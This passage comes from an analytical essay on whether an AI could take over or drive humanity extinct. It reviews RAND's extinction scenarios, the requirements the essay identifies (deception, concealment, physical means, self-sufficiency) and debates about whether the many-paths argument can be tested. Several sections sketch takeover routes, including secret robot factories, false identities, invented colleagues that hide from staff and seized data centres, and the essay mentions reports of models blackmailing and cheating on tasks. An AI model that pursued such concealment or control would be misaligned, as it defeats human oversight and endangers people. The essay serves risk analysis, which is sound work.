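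Disease came closer. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. His team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill them. The team could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, and could not rule it out.

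In the climate scenario, the team found what they called a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. Speeding up ordinary warming would not be enough to cause extinction, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. The team could not see clearly how an AI would be instrumental in this, since somebody would have to run chemical production on an enormous scale without the world's monitors noticing.

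The team mostly assessed the threats one at a time, although they acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine them. A disease would not need to be as lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving towns, and a smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Combining threats makes extinction more likely than the separate assessments suggest, but it is also harder for the AI, which would have to prepare several operations in secret.

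### What an AI would need in every case

From the three cases the team drew four things that an AI would need to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- the ability to work with key "cyber-physical" systems, meaning machinery that computers control;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection.

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. He also thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. Three cases can't prove that every method needs all four. Still, most of the four are general enough to apply to the takeover stories too, which RAND did not examine. Every story assumes that the AI has a suitable objective, and the table shows how each story meets the other three needs.

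| What the AI needs | Molecular machines | Karnofsky's copies | Sable | The adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way to act on the physical world | The machines themselves | Rented property, drones, other equipment | Hired and bribed people, robots in a barn | Robots and drones that people buy |
| Concealment | The machines are too small to see | Needed until the headquarters can survive discovery | Needed for months, until the virus is out | Needed for years, in every leading laboratory |
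| Independence from human workers | Sunlight and air | Servers and equipment at the headquarters | Humanoid robots, built after the virus | Robots that take over jobs gradually |

Yudkowsky's molecular machines would satisfy every row of the table at once. The other stories have to fill each row separately and more slowly. Refuting nanotechnology doesn't make those stories less likely, because they never relied on it. But a reader who thought takeover would be easy because of nanotechnology has no reason to think the other stories would be easy too.

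Of the table's rows, independence from human workers is the hardest for an AI to achieve in RAND's scenarios. The team argued that if an AI used drones to spread a disease, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. The AI would still need electricity to kill the survivors in isolated communities, but the power stations would be losing their staff.

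### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to human survival, answered RAND the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It complains that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three methods, and that people cannot predict what something vastly smarter than themselves will do. Its main objection is that the team assessed whether AI could kill everyone, which people who seize power by force seldom do. They show enough strength, and destroy enough of the other side's ability to resist, that the rest give in.

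The Observatory cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. By that count, a conqueror had to kill roughly 0.01% of the population. Once an AI held power, it would have no reason to hurry and could bring about extinction by any means. It might order one part of the population to kill another with simple weapons, as regimes have done in past genocides.

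The 0.01% figure covers only deaths, but the Dutch surrendered to troops who had already crossed their border, so an AI that wanted the same result would need a substitute for those troops. A commenter also accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could kill everyone. That is a fair defence of RAND's narrow finding, but the dispute over nanotechnology has always been about takeover, so the Observatory's question is more relevant.

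The many-paths reply is that an AI could take over without killing everyone directly. This does not dispute RAND's conclusion that direct killing would be very hard. If an AI could take over another way, some items on RAND's list may still apply while others may not.

The objective is the easiest to change. An AI can want control without wanting anybody dead, and control is useful for many purposes. The AI still needs physical means, though it might get them by commanding soldiers and officials instead of machines. Deception becomes even more important, because the Observatory imagines an AI that manipulates social and traditional media until people no longer want to resist, and that robs banks or cryptocurrency exchanges to pay for help.

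The many-paths reply weakens the case for one requirement, independence from human workers, more than any other. Occupiers order the existing staff of a conquered country's power stations to keep working, and dictators have held power for decades while depending entirely on other people's labour. An AI could do the same and have its subjects build their own replacements. So an AI would need this independence for a sudden attack that leaves few people alive, or for extinction at any speed, but it could gain control without it. Until the replacements were ready, its subjects could still strike or cut off supplies.

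In a smaller dispute, the Observatory objects that RAND's disease scenario requires capable robots to be widespread, when an AI could hire people instead. But the passage that The Sociable quotes allows for human assistance as an alternative to robots. The two positions are probably compatible, because hired people could begin such an attack but would be among its victims, and machines would then have to pursue isolated survivors.

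### A solar panel and two robots

The most concrete argument about self-sufficiency took place online in 2025, between Steven Byrnes and a commenter who thought that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes down to logistics. The commenter argued that with the kind of nanotechnology Drexler envisioned, an AI could sustain itself from local resources, without supply lines. Without that technology, an AI that wrecked the human economy would also destroy the trade that supplies its chips and robots. The commenter was willing to suppose that some technology could replace those supply lines, as long as developing it took at least a year of real-world experiments.

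Byrnes was willing to suppose that exotic nanotechnology is impossible. He thought a superintelligence could still earn or steal a great deal of money within days or weeks and break into almost every computer system. It could then hire, bribe, threaten or trick people to get them to prevent rival AIs and release new diseases. If the electricity grid failed as a result, the AI could rebuild as long as it had at least one chip connected to a solar panel and one remotely operated robot that could build more. He expected it to have many of both, in many places.

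The commenter answered that such equipment depends on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months. The commenter guessed that an AI that had not automated the economy beforehand would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots. It would have few easily reached resources left and very little computing power.

Byrnes then simplified the question by imagining that every human dies at the same moment and one AI remains, about as clever as John von Neumann. It runs on one chip, powered by a solar panel, and controls two robots. Each time the robots scavenge another chip and panel, they add another copy of the AI, and they can assemble more robots from salvaged parts. He asked what exactly would break within weeks.

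Solar panels last about 30 years. Chips reportedly last for decades, and an AI that could not replace them would keep them cool and free of dust. Ordinary houses contain usable chips. Students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control. Good engineers can build impressive mechanical hands from common parts.

The commenter replied that generators would fail and the AI would have no power within two weeks. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel for this reason. He granted that home solar systems often switch off when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire. Solar panels could supply enough energy, since a chip that draws 400 watts around the clock uses about 10 kilowatt-hours a day, which five large roof panels can produce in a sunny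 place.

The commenter then conceded that an AI with its own solar supply could rebuild supply chains from nothing, "painfully and slowly", and would therefore threaten human existence if its aims were hostile. The objection had been aimed at an AI that relied on the grid. Byrnes had also accepted that the growing population of AIs would take a long while to make its own chips. He expected it to succeed because it could use a far simpler process than today's industry does. Electron beams write circuits in finer detail than chipmakers' present machines, and the equipment is much easier to build, but chipmakers avoid the method because it is slow. An AI with no competitors could fill square kilometres of warehouse with slow machines.

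The two ended up agreeing that an AI could in principle sustain itself without humans or a new technology, but they disagreed about how long it would take. The commenter insisted that the time matters. If AIs outside the big companies' data centres can do little for months or years, then developers who watch and restrict an untrusted AI have a much better chance of stopping it, and an AI may prefer a bargain to a rebellion. Time hardly matters in Byrnes's thought experiment, because everyone who could interfere with his robots is already dead.

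The argument depends heavily on that condition. Byrnes said he was not claiming it was realistic and had introduced it to find out where the two disagreed. But it requires all humans to die at once. Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria were supposed to achieve that, and RAND's team could not establish that any existing means would. If a disease killed 99.99% of people, the two robots would face about 800,000 survivors, who would also be collecting solar panels and could smash a robot they met. The AI might be scattered so widely that they never found all of it. Still, the reply about self-sufficiency works only if the AI already has a way to kill everyone at once, so it doesn't fully answer the shared-requirements objection.

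Byrnes also compared an AI to Stalin, who became a dictator with only human intelligence, although others could in theory have jailed him. The commenter agreed that a successful AI takeover would probably go this way. However, Stalin waited a long time, already held the office of General Secretary, and made and broke alliances to gain more power. Other people handled the supplies, and he took over an existing industrial base. The comparison supports the idea that an AI could take over from inside institutions, where self-sufficiency can come late. It does little to show that an AI could attack early and rebuild a civilisation from scrap.

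### Where an AI can run, and who works for it

Byrnes supposes that a human-level AI will need about one chip. If it needs a building full of them, scavenging chips from houses won't work. *Set Sail For Fail?*, by José Luis Ricón, a blogger who takes the risk seriously but doubts its more extravagant versions, gives some figures. GPT-3, released in 2020, took up about 350 gigabytes of memory, and Google's PaLM about a terabyte. Home computers have far less, and splitting a model across many of them over the internet makes it slow. Ricón concluded that an AI could usefully copy itself only to large data centres, which a handful of companies own. If those companies had good security, they could stop its spread even if nearly every personal computer were insecure.

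This would make large computers another shared requirement, missing from RAND's list. Carl Shulman, who reviewed Ricón's draft, thought spreading the work over many machines was more feasible than Ricón believed, and that an AI could take over a large share of a data centre without the owner noticing. Another reviewer sent Ricón a simulation of training large models over the internet. Training slowed by a factor of 1.3 to 3.5, with the worst result for 64 powerful chips in eight cities on three continents. Others pointed to methods for shrinking models. Ricón accepted that he might be wrong if models became small enough to run on unprotected servers. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, more efficient than the models Ricón measured, so neither man's evidence settles what such a system will need.

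In his essay, Ricón granted the critics nearly everything. He assumed that nanotechnology beyond present biology is impossible, that an AI cannot improve itself much, and that it manipulates people no better than the best human con artist. He also assumed that the AI had a harmful goal and no safeguards. Its remaining advantages were speed, perfect memory and better planning. He pictured a company the size of Google whose staff think a hundred times faster than normal, remember everything they want to and share thoughts directly. He judged that such a company would be able to endanger humanity if people allowed it enough time.

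Ricón then tried to write out how this could happen. In one of his sketches, the AI registers a company under a false identity and hires an assistant to represent a founder who never appears in person. The company builds robots until the factory can run itself. The AI invents extra colleagues on the internal message system so that the real staff don't wonder how so few people achieve so much. Ricón himself noted that employees talk about exciting jobs, that someone would eventually find a fully automated factory, and that the factory would need defences against air attack, which the AI might buy in a corrupt country.

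After a few such sketches, Ricón concluded that without nanotechnology an AI needs either human cooperation or a good number of general-purpose robots "to gain any meaningful advantage". He doubted that an AI could design good robots without trial and error and experts on the spot. He therefore thought an AI would not begin with a deadly pandemic, because it would still need people to get physical resources for it. In Byrnes's scenario, the AI releases a disease early and rebuilds afterwards, whereas Ricón expects it to build a base that doesn't depend on people before it attacks them.

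Ricón is sceptical about how much human cooperation an AI could get by persuasion. Hitler's oratory worked because Germans already felt humiliated after the First World War and he shared the feeling. Ricón argues that no speaker could have won Germany over to making paperclips. Advertisers have had strong reasons to look for surprising manipulation techniques and have not found many. But the AI in Ricón's sketches doesn't need unusual powers of persuasion, because it pays salaries and most people who work for a company never meet its founder.

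### Whether more intelligence means more power

Nearly all these stories assume that a more intelligent AI will be able to turn its intelligence into control. Katja Grace, a researcher who founded AI Impacts, questions this assumption in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares a Stone Age genius who struggles all day for a pot of water with an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from knowledge that many people have accumulated and the markets, banks and networks through which they cooperate. Intelligence helped create these things, but the American's own intelligence contributed almost nothing.

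We should therefore not expect an AI a little smarter than any person to outdo human society at making weapons. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. A person's power also depends on employment, property, rights and trust. An AI may have none of these, and its owner may keep everything it earns. If AI gets its power mainly by dealing with society, people can limit that power by limiting what they let it do.

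Grace adds evidence that cleverness seldom overwhelms other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not run the world. This evidence is weak because salaries measure what employers will pay for one clever person, who can't make copies of themselves, and because differences among humans may tell us little about an intelligence far beyond the human range. Her comparison with the Manhattan Project is stronger, because it concerns how much thought and labour a large undertaking takes.

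Even that comparison applies mainly to a single AI. Grace says that the results of greater intelligence will not resemble the achievements of a society unless the AI is as large as a society, and Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would be that large. She allows that AI systems could be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and coordinating with one another. She also writes that AIs together as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over the world, while AIs slightly more capable than von Neumann could not. The part of her argument that still counts against the copies is that they would hold no property or office and would start out working for their owners.

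She also argues that the items on RAND's list are connected. Taking over the universe would help with almost any goal, but for most goals it would take far too much effort and risk to be worth considering. Whether an AI makes takeover an objective therefore depends partly on how hard the other requirements are. If an AI could build molecular machines in a week, seizing control might be the obvious way to get what it wanted. If it would first have to run secret factories for ten years and risk deletion the whole time, an AI with modest goals might do better by doing its job. Without a fast technology, a takeover would be harder, and some AIs might also have no reason to attempt one. An AI with boundless goals, or one that expected people to delete it anyway, would have less reason to hold back.

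Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. She also thinks AIs with little property, few rights and little trust might still take power in the long run if nothing else changed.

### When people supply what is missing

The requirements that Ricón, Grace and RAND's team describe are scarce for an AI that has to obtain them against human resistance, but people may provide them for their own reasons. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that present systems cannot make humanity lose control. According to Axios, they would have to get much better at planning independently over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Developers are deliberately working on long-term planning, and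 customers give AI access to real-world systems when they connect it to their equipment. No customer asks for concealment or resistance to shutdown, but Axios also points to recent cases in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously.

Physical control may change fastest. A separate RAND paper on robotics and frontier AI raises the possibility that millions of robots already in use might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also says that robots are likely to do more good than harm in most contexts, and that existing security practices would help if companies applied them properly. A capable, mass-produced robot would do the physical work for Karnofsky's headquarters, staff Ricón's secret factory and replace the workers the adviser's subjects still need. Once companies started selling such a robot, all the paths that fail without one would become easier at the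 same time.

Shared requirements also help the defence. Most of Vermeer's recommendations address a single threat: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance of disease. Ricón would rather protect what an AI needs on any path, starting with the large data centres, and he thinks this may be more practical than making AI systems safe. One of his reviewers, Ivan Vendrov, compared this to making self-driving cars safe by raising the barriers along the motorway, and expected it to cost far more than building safer AI. Ricón accepted that making one system safe should be cheaper than adapting the whole world to it, but thought the wider defences were still worth having because some people will build dangerous systems on purpose.

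## The case that the argument cannot be tested

Some critics say that every path to takeover needs capable robots or large data centres, a claim people can check. Others think the many-paths reply cannot be tested. They say that when someone shows one method won't work, defenders of the reply name another, or say a superintelligence would find a method that no human can foresee. If no result could count against the reply, its survival so far is no evidence that it is true.

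### An essay about motives

Barnett and two colleagues made a general version of this charge in November 2025, in a criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating human labour, so they have a commercial interest in the book being wrong. They open by acknowledging that their critics say the company's work will destroy the world.

Barnett and colleagues concentrate on the book's claim about what AIs will want. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if companies keep training AIs by anything like present methods, the AIs will end up with preferences very different from ours. They think such AIs, once more powerful than people, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that has passed some test on existing systems, but agree it would be unreasonable to ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence.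 They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligences.

Barnett and colleagues also think the evidence so far counts against the argument. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and often give them new tools, yet rarely catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies train a chatbot repeatedly until it sounds friendly, so its friendliness reveals little about its aims. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would discredit anyone's good behaviour. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without some specific sign. The record of good behaviour has become less clean since they wrote, with Axios describing cases of malicious AI agents in 2026.

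Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems. Their online appendix lists cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, which they say look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues find the same behaviour distinctly human. Such cases can't settle whether the drives are alien unless the two sides agree beforehand which kinds of misbehaviour would count. Barnett and colleagues see this as part of a pattern in which Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, and then said their theory had been compatible with the evidence all along.

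The essay ends by comparing the book to theology, on the grounds that Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist and arrive at a choice between salvation and extinction. This goes beyond calling the book wrong, since belief in a flat Earth is also wrong but starts from things people have seen. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made a similar complaint. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out his reasoning as a chain of premises, one of which classes claims without testable hypotheses as religious speculation. In that reconstruction, however, his conclusion also depends on the premise that the arguments contradict themselves by imagining an AI able to destroy the world and yet derailed by a bug.

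This material bears mainly on motives. A friendly chatbot may be evidence about what future AIs will want, but not about whether a hostile one could win. Defenders of the many-paths reply assume the AI is hostile. To charge them with untestability, a critic has to show that they treat claims about methods the way Yudkowsky and Soares allegedly treat claims about motives.

### The same charge against methods

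One reader of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the narrower charge in an online discussion. He had looked for a single line of argument and found a list of alternative possibilities, all ending in something like extinction. He complained that whenever a critic ruled out one path, a new one would appear, and he compared the exercise to cutting heads off a hydra. His complaint covered the paths to superintelligence as well as what happens afterwards. His example was Bostrom's suggestion that a push to copy the human brain in software might produce a brain-inspired AI before the copy was finished. He thought this was too vague to refute.

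Another critic described how defenders of the premise that AI is unlike any earlier technology keep evidence from counting against it. They place superintelligence outside every historical sample, so no record of past technologies applies to it. They assume that intelligence can overcome any bottleneck. They also describe the imagined system so vaguely that it can differ from a proposed comparison in whatever way they need.

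The charge that the argument cannot be tested fits some defenders much better than others. Karnofsky's headquarters and the adviser with its robots are definite proposals. A critic can ask who signs the lease, or how the sabotage stays hidden in every laboratory, and the answers can be bad. Replacing a refuted proposal with another definite one is ordinary argument, just as an engineer can try a new bridge design after one fails. The charge is much stronger against the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which the last resort is a channel that nobody can foresee today, because a critic can't examine a method that hasn't been described.

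Even specific proposals can accumulate for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes an argument from the economics blog Marginal Revolution that destruction is easier to describe than the complicated ways a society holds together, so people become more pessimistic the longer they discuss the future from a blank slate. If that is right, a long list of takeover paths partly reflects how long people have been thinking about takeover. The argument's weakness, to which the post's title alludes, is that being unable to foresee the future gives no reason to expect a safe one.

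### What kind of claim "some path exists" is

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. He noticed that what he called strictly existential statements fail this test. An example is "There is a white raven", which places no limit on where or when the raven lives. One white raven would prove it, but no number of black ones would refute it, because the white one may be somewhere nobody has looked.

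The many-paths reply has this form at its core. Let W(m) mean that a sufficiently capable AI could take over by method m. The two sides then hold:

- defender: ∃m W(m), some method works;
- sceptic: ∀m ¬W(m), no method works.

Suppose critics show that an AI could not take over with nanotechnology, an engineered virus or a secret robot factory. The defender's claim that some method would work could still be true. If there is no end to the possible methods, ruling them out one by one can never disprove it.

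Adding "or something we haven't thought of" makes the list of paths endless. If a defender instead commits to a finite list, such as Sotala's table, critics can go through it entry by entry and might finish. Limits on place and time help in the same way, so "there is a white raven in this cage" is easy to refute.

Critics can also refute an endless list by finding a law that covers all of it. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, so nobody needs to examine each proposal. RAND's team and Ricón were looking for something like this when they asked what every takeover or extinction path requires. Critics can therefore still argue against the reply, even though it claims only that some path exists. But they can't win by refuting methods one at a time, as titotal's work on diamondoid bacteria did for a single method.

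The claim has another loose part, the words "sufficiently capable". If an AI tries to take over and fails, a defender can say that it wasn't capable enough. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, meet this difficulty when they define a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

They grant that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that the formula is only conceptual shorthand without one. The same is true of the capability in the many-paths reply. Unless somebody says how capable the AI has to be, no failed attempt can count against the reply.

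### A security hole that nobody has found

Defenders can point out that engineers routinely take claims of this form seriously. "This software has a security hole" also claims that something exists. One working attack proves it, but years without an attack don't refute it. People don't call a security engineer unscientific for expecting a hole in a program that has passed every test. One participant in the online discussion made the same point about aircraft. Engineers can prevent one fatal defect and still expect another, and this doesn't make safety engineering untestable.

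In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, works out the logic in detail. Watching somebody break into a system shows that it is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because a successful attack may not have happened yet. Herley concludes that a claim that some event will occur can be verified but never falsified, unless it includes a time limit. For example, he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that somebody will eventually guess it.

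The comparison also holds for how attackers behave. Herley notes that an attacker may leave one weakness alone because another route to the same goal is easier, so a defence can block what it was meant to block without reducing break-ins. This is the many-paths reply applied to computer security, where it is plainly sound.

But Herley criticises this kind of reasoning, and his objections also apply here. If a security expert says "you are not secure unless you do X", no evidence can show that X is unnecessary. New information can only add precautions to the list, so useless ones accumulate. One of his examples is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and passwords of ordinary strength would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Following the advice is sufficient to stop one breach from spreading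 to other accounts, but experts had presented it as necessary. Experts also disagree widely about which precautions matter most, and when claims are untestable they can only compare assumptions. A government that treated every conceivable takeover path as a reason for action would have the same trouble deciding what to do first.

Herley especially criticizes conditions that can be stretched. If a claim holds only "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", nobody can convincingly show that the condition was met and the attack still failed. The condition "given a sufficiently intelligent AI" has the same problem.

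The comparison with software fails because the general expectation that an AI could find a way to take over lacks comparable evidence. Security engineers expect holes because people have found them in system after system, including some that ran for years without trouble. The finder can usually demonstrate the hole on a copy of the program, and others can repeat the attack. No AI has ever taken over the world, and there is no copy of the world on which to test a takeover. The closest thing defenders have to such a record is the history of invention. One of them told titotal that the same reasoning in 1600 would have ruled out automobiles, because engineers then had no way to build them. That is a fair warning against assuming that no method exists because one cannot see it. But automobiles took about three centuries to arrive, and the example is better evidence for surprising new technologies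 than for takeover with existing means.

Computer break-ins and AI takeovers also differ in what the attacker stands to lose. Herley reports that security experts often assume an attacker will do whatever he can, and justify this by saying that many attacks on computers cost almost nothing. An attacker loses little from a failed break-in and can try again the next day. A failed takeover might get the AI deleted and its successors locked down, so going from "could" to "would" requires an argument about motives and odds, like the one Grace makes.

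Security research also suggests what a better practice might look like. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that claims of security should improve through counterexamples, as Popper thought scientific theories do and the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos thought theorems do. Somebody states a guarantee, somebody else breaks it, and the next guarantee is more careful. In the takeover debate, mostly the sceptics' claims have gone through this process. For example, their old doubts about protein prediction and internet access did not last.

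### Whether the sceptics are equally exposed

Defenders reply that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival, when the two lead us to expect different observations. One defender illustrated this with a dog sitting in a burning room. Some onlookers say the fire will go out, while a pessimist says it will grow, heat the room and kill the dog. Each rise in temperature is evidence for the pessimist and against these onlookers. Other onlookers agree that the fire will grow but think the dog will somehow survive. They and the pessimist expect the same observations until the end, so if the pessimist's view is untestable, theirs is too.

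The same defender complained that for years most people had said AGI was not coming and wouldn't kill everyone if it did. As AI improved, the defender said, they dropped the first claim and then dismissed the warning that AGI would kill everyone as unfalsifiable, without giving any credit to the people who had been right that AGI was coming.

An opponent in that discussion replied that falsifiability isn't symmetrical. If one person says that Jesus will return and another says he won't, a return tomorrow would refute the second person, but a day without one wouldn't refute the first. The defender answered that such a day is still slight evidence against a return, since the believer must have thought there was some chance of it happening that day.

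Both are right, because they use the word in different senses. In Popper's sense, a successful takeover would refute the sceptics' claim that no method works, but no such event could refute the defenders' claim that some method does. In practice this difference helps less than it seems to, because the only observation that would refute the sceptics would come too late to be useful. Until then, a sceptic and a defender who both expect AIs to become very capable may agree about nearly everything they will see.

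Herley's analysis suggests how the two sides differ. If a security proof wrongly assumes that an attacker can't do something, a successful attack exposes the mistake, but no observation can expose a wrong assumption that an attacker can do something. Sceptics tend to claim that AIs can't do something, and their narrower claims can be refuted. Cowie and colleagues' experiments overturned part of titotal's account of what a molecular tool could do, and the commenter who debated self-sufficiency with Byrnes conceded that an AI with its own solar panels could keep going. The general claim that some path exists has never been open to refutation in this way.

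### Hard to check and still possibly true

Untestability would be a poor reason to call the many-paths reply false. One participant in the debates about AI risk argued that if a claim is unfalsifiable then so is its denial, and that a rule that counted against both would be useless. The logic isn't quite correct, since the denial of a strictly existential statement is falsifiable. For example, a white raven refutes "there are no white ravens". But the conclusion still holds, because whether people can test a claim depends on what they can observe, and dangerous things may be hard to observe.

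Some defenders expect dangerous AI to be hard to observe in advance. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that the relevant behaviour may not appear, or may be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. He thought that logical arguments are evidence too, and that when experiments do produce the behaviour, people dismiss them as artificial. Sceptics could similarly dismiss a successful staged takeover of a simulated company by saying that real companies are different.

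In the discussion of Bostrom's book, someone asked how a follower of Popper would test the claim that a nuclear war in which bombs hit hundreds of cities would be a disaster. The reader who had complained about the hydra answered that people can explode one bomb in a desert, measure the effects and work out what many bombs would do to cities. Nobody can safely build one superintelligence to see what it does. This is a good answer, but experimenters can also test parts of some takeover paths. They can study whether many copies of an AI keep a secret from their supervisors, or whether an AI can run a warehouse with no staff, without giving it the chance to take over. Sienicki and Sienicki break a catastrophe into steps, from the first harmful event through its spread to people's failure to stop it and recover, and insist that each step needs its own argument. They add that blocking a step lowers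 the risk of that pathway, but that judging the overall risk also requires examining the alternatives.

Yudkowsky has a different defence, that endpoints are easier to predict than the route to them. This is sometimes true. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in a billion billion. Barnett, in an earlier online exchange about the institute's work, called the defence a cop-out that reverses the usual pattern in forecasting. Others in that exchange pointed out that people who really know an endpoint can usually predict something that happens before it. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will strike the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before then, even if she can't say what colour it is. People who forecast how many would catch covid after five months also had a forecast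 for two months.

The atom is a special case because physicists have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay. The chess program in Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy is another, because people know it is stronger from having seen it win. Defenders who claim to know how a contest with a superintelligence would end need some other source for that knowledge.

### Predictions that defenders did make

Barnett complained that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before disaster strikes. The institute's first blog post, from 2007, argued that intelligence is powerful, and one participant in the debates listed what it implied AIs could do. They could do interesting things over the internet without a body, get money and be charismatic. They could also send a ship to Mars, prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics,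 and cure ageing.

The modest items on the list have held up. AIs now routinely act over the internet, and they are charming enough that Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of users whom chatbots drove into delusion. Nobody has seen an AI do the grander things. But the participant who made the list noticed a flaw in using it as a test. The items all say what an AI *can* do, without saying when, so nobody would have had to withdraw any of them if the chatbots of 2025 had been charmless. The items also concern what intelligence can achieve in general. A takeover requires such abilities, but they fall well short of a takeover.

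Defenders also made predictions that could fail, and some did. Critics recall that Yudkowsky expected a small group to write a program that would then improve itself, and that he repeatedly played down the importance of computing power. Today's leading systems come from very large training runs on a great deal of hardware. A defender replied that Yudkowsky was not simply wrong, because better algorithms account for about half of the progress towards AGI in recent decades. For this dispute, his conclusion matters more than how accurate his predictions were. The account of how a dangerous AI would arise changed a great deal, but the conclusion that it would win stayed the same. A critic can fairly take this as a sign that the conclusion never depended on the account. A defender can answer, in line with the many-paths reply, that a dangerous AI could arise and win in more than one way.

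Two predictions bear more directly on takeover with existing means. Sotala listed profit and trust among the reasons people might release an AI from confinement, and companies have since given their systems much of that freedom. His reasoning about a major strategic advantage also suggests that there will be early attacks by AIs too weak to win. The malicious acts that Axios described don't confirm this, because acting maliciously is not the same as trying to gain control.

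Karnofsky's argument is the easiest to test. Once a human-level AI exists, anyone who knows how much computing power was used to train it and how much each copy needs to run can check his estimate of how many copies could run.

### How sure anyone can be

Critics who accept all these replies still object to how confident some defenders are. A claim that is hard to check may still be true, but people who can't check it should find it hard to be nearly certain of it. Barnett took several people at the institute to believe that the chance of catastrophe this century was above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He argued that a model of reality good enough to support such a confident forecast should also yield predictions that let outsiders test the model before any catastrophe. Another critic compared the situation to a prophecy of supernatural doom, where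 people reasonably ask to see a smaller miracle first.

A participant in the same exchange turned this into a dilemma. People at the institute seem to have grown more confident over the years. If evidence such as the success of language models made them more confident, then the opposite evidence should have made them less confident, and their view was testable. If no evidence could have lowered their confidence, then the evidence they did see can't justify raising it.

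This objection counts heavily against a defender who answers each refutation with a new method and stays exactly as confident as before, because that confidence can't have depended on the methods. It doesn't apply to defenders who claim much less. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of takeover by some path, and wants precautions on that basis, doesn't claim to know how the contest would end. Nor does the objection support sceptics who are nearly certain that no path exists, because they haven't examined the unknown methods either.

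### What would count against the reply

To make the many-paths reply testable, a defender would have to name a level of capability and a date. Otherwise, any failure could be explained by saying the AI wasn't yet clever enough. If both were named, several observations would count against the reply, though none would refute it outright.

- AIs that plan better than human experts keep failing to take control of realistic simulated organisations or countries, and more capable AIs do no better. This would weaken the argument from the stronger player.
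- When large numbers of copies work together in tests, some copy regularly exposes the others' plans. This would weaken Karnofsky's scenario and any other that needs a widely shared secret.
- Capable robots become common, and AIs still can't keep a power station or a chip factory running without people. This would count against every path on which the AI eventually does without human workers.
- AIs go on improving at mathematics and programming but stop improving at predicting and steering governments and companies. The AI would then be unlikely to find a replacement for each blocked path.
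- Specialists try for years to write out one complete path with existing means, and each attempt fails at a step that critics can point to.

The defenders whose arguments appear above have not committed themselves to any of these, although some accept the principle. One suggested that both sides agree in advance on observations that would make Bostrom's claims more or less likely, but admitted that they would often disagree about which observations were relevant, such as whether the design of bird brains has any bearing on how fast machine intelligence could grow. Another conceded that *Superintelligence* would have been more impressive if Bostrom had made bold near-term predictions that came true. He could recall only one, that the surge of interest in AI would not collapse, and he didn't have the book with him to check.

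## How far one refuted path should lower the estimate

Refuting paths to takeover one at a time cannot disprove the claim that some path exists, but each refutation can still make the claim less likely. How much less depends on how plausible the remaining paths are and whether they would fail for the same reason.

Take an AI that is capable and wants control. Let c be the probability that it gets the things every path needs, such as concealment and a way to act on the physical world. Let q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ be the chances that each path works once the AI has those things. If the paths are independent, so that the success of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that they all fail is the product of the terms (1 − q). The chance of a takeover is therefore:

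P(takeover) = c × [1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)]

### An even list and a lopsided list

Suppose a defender names four paths, one through new technology and three through existing means. The table gives two sets of chances, which are illustrative rather than measured.

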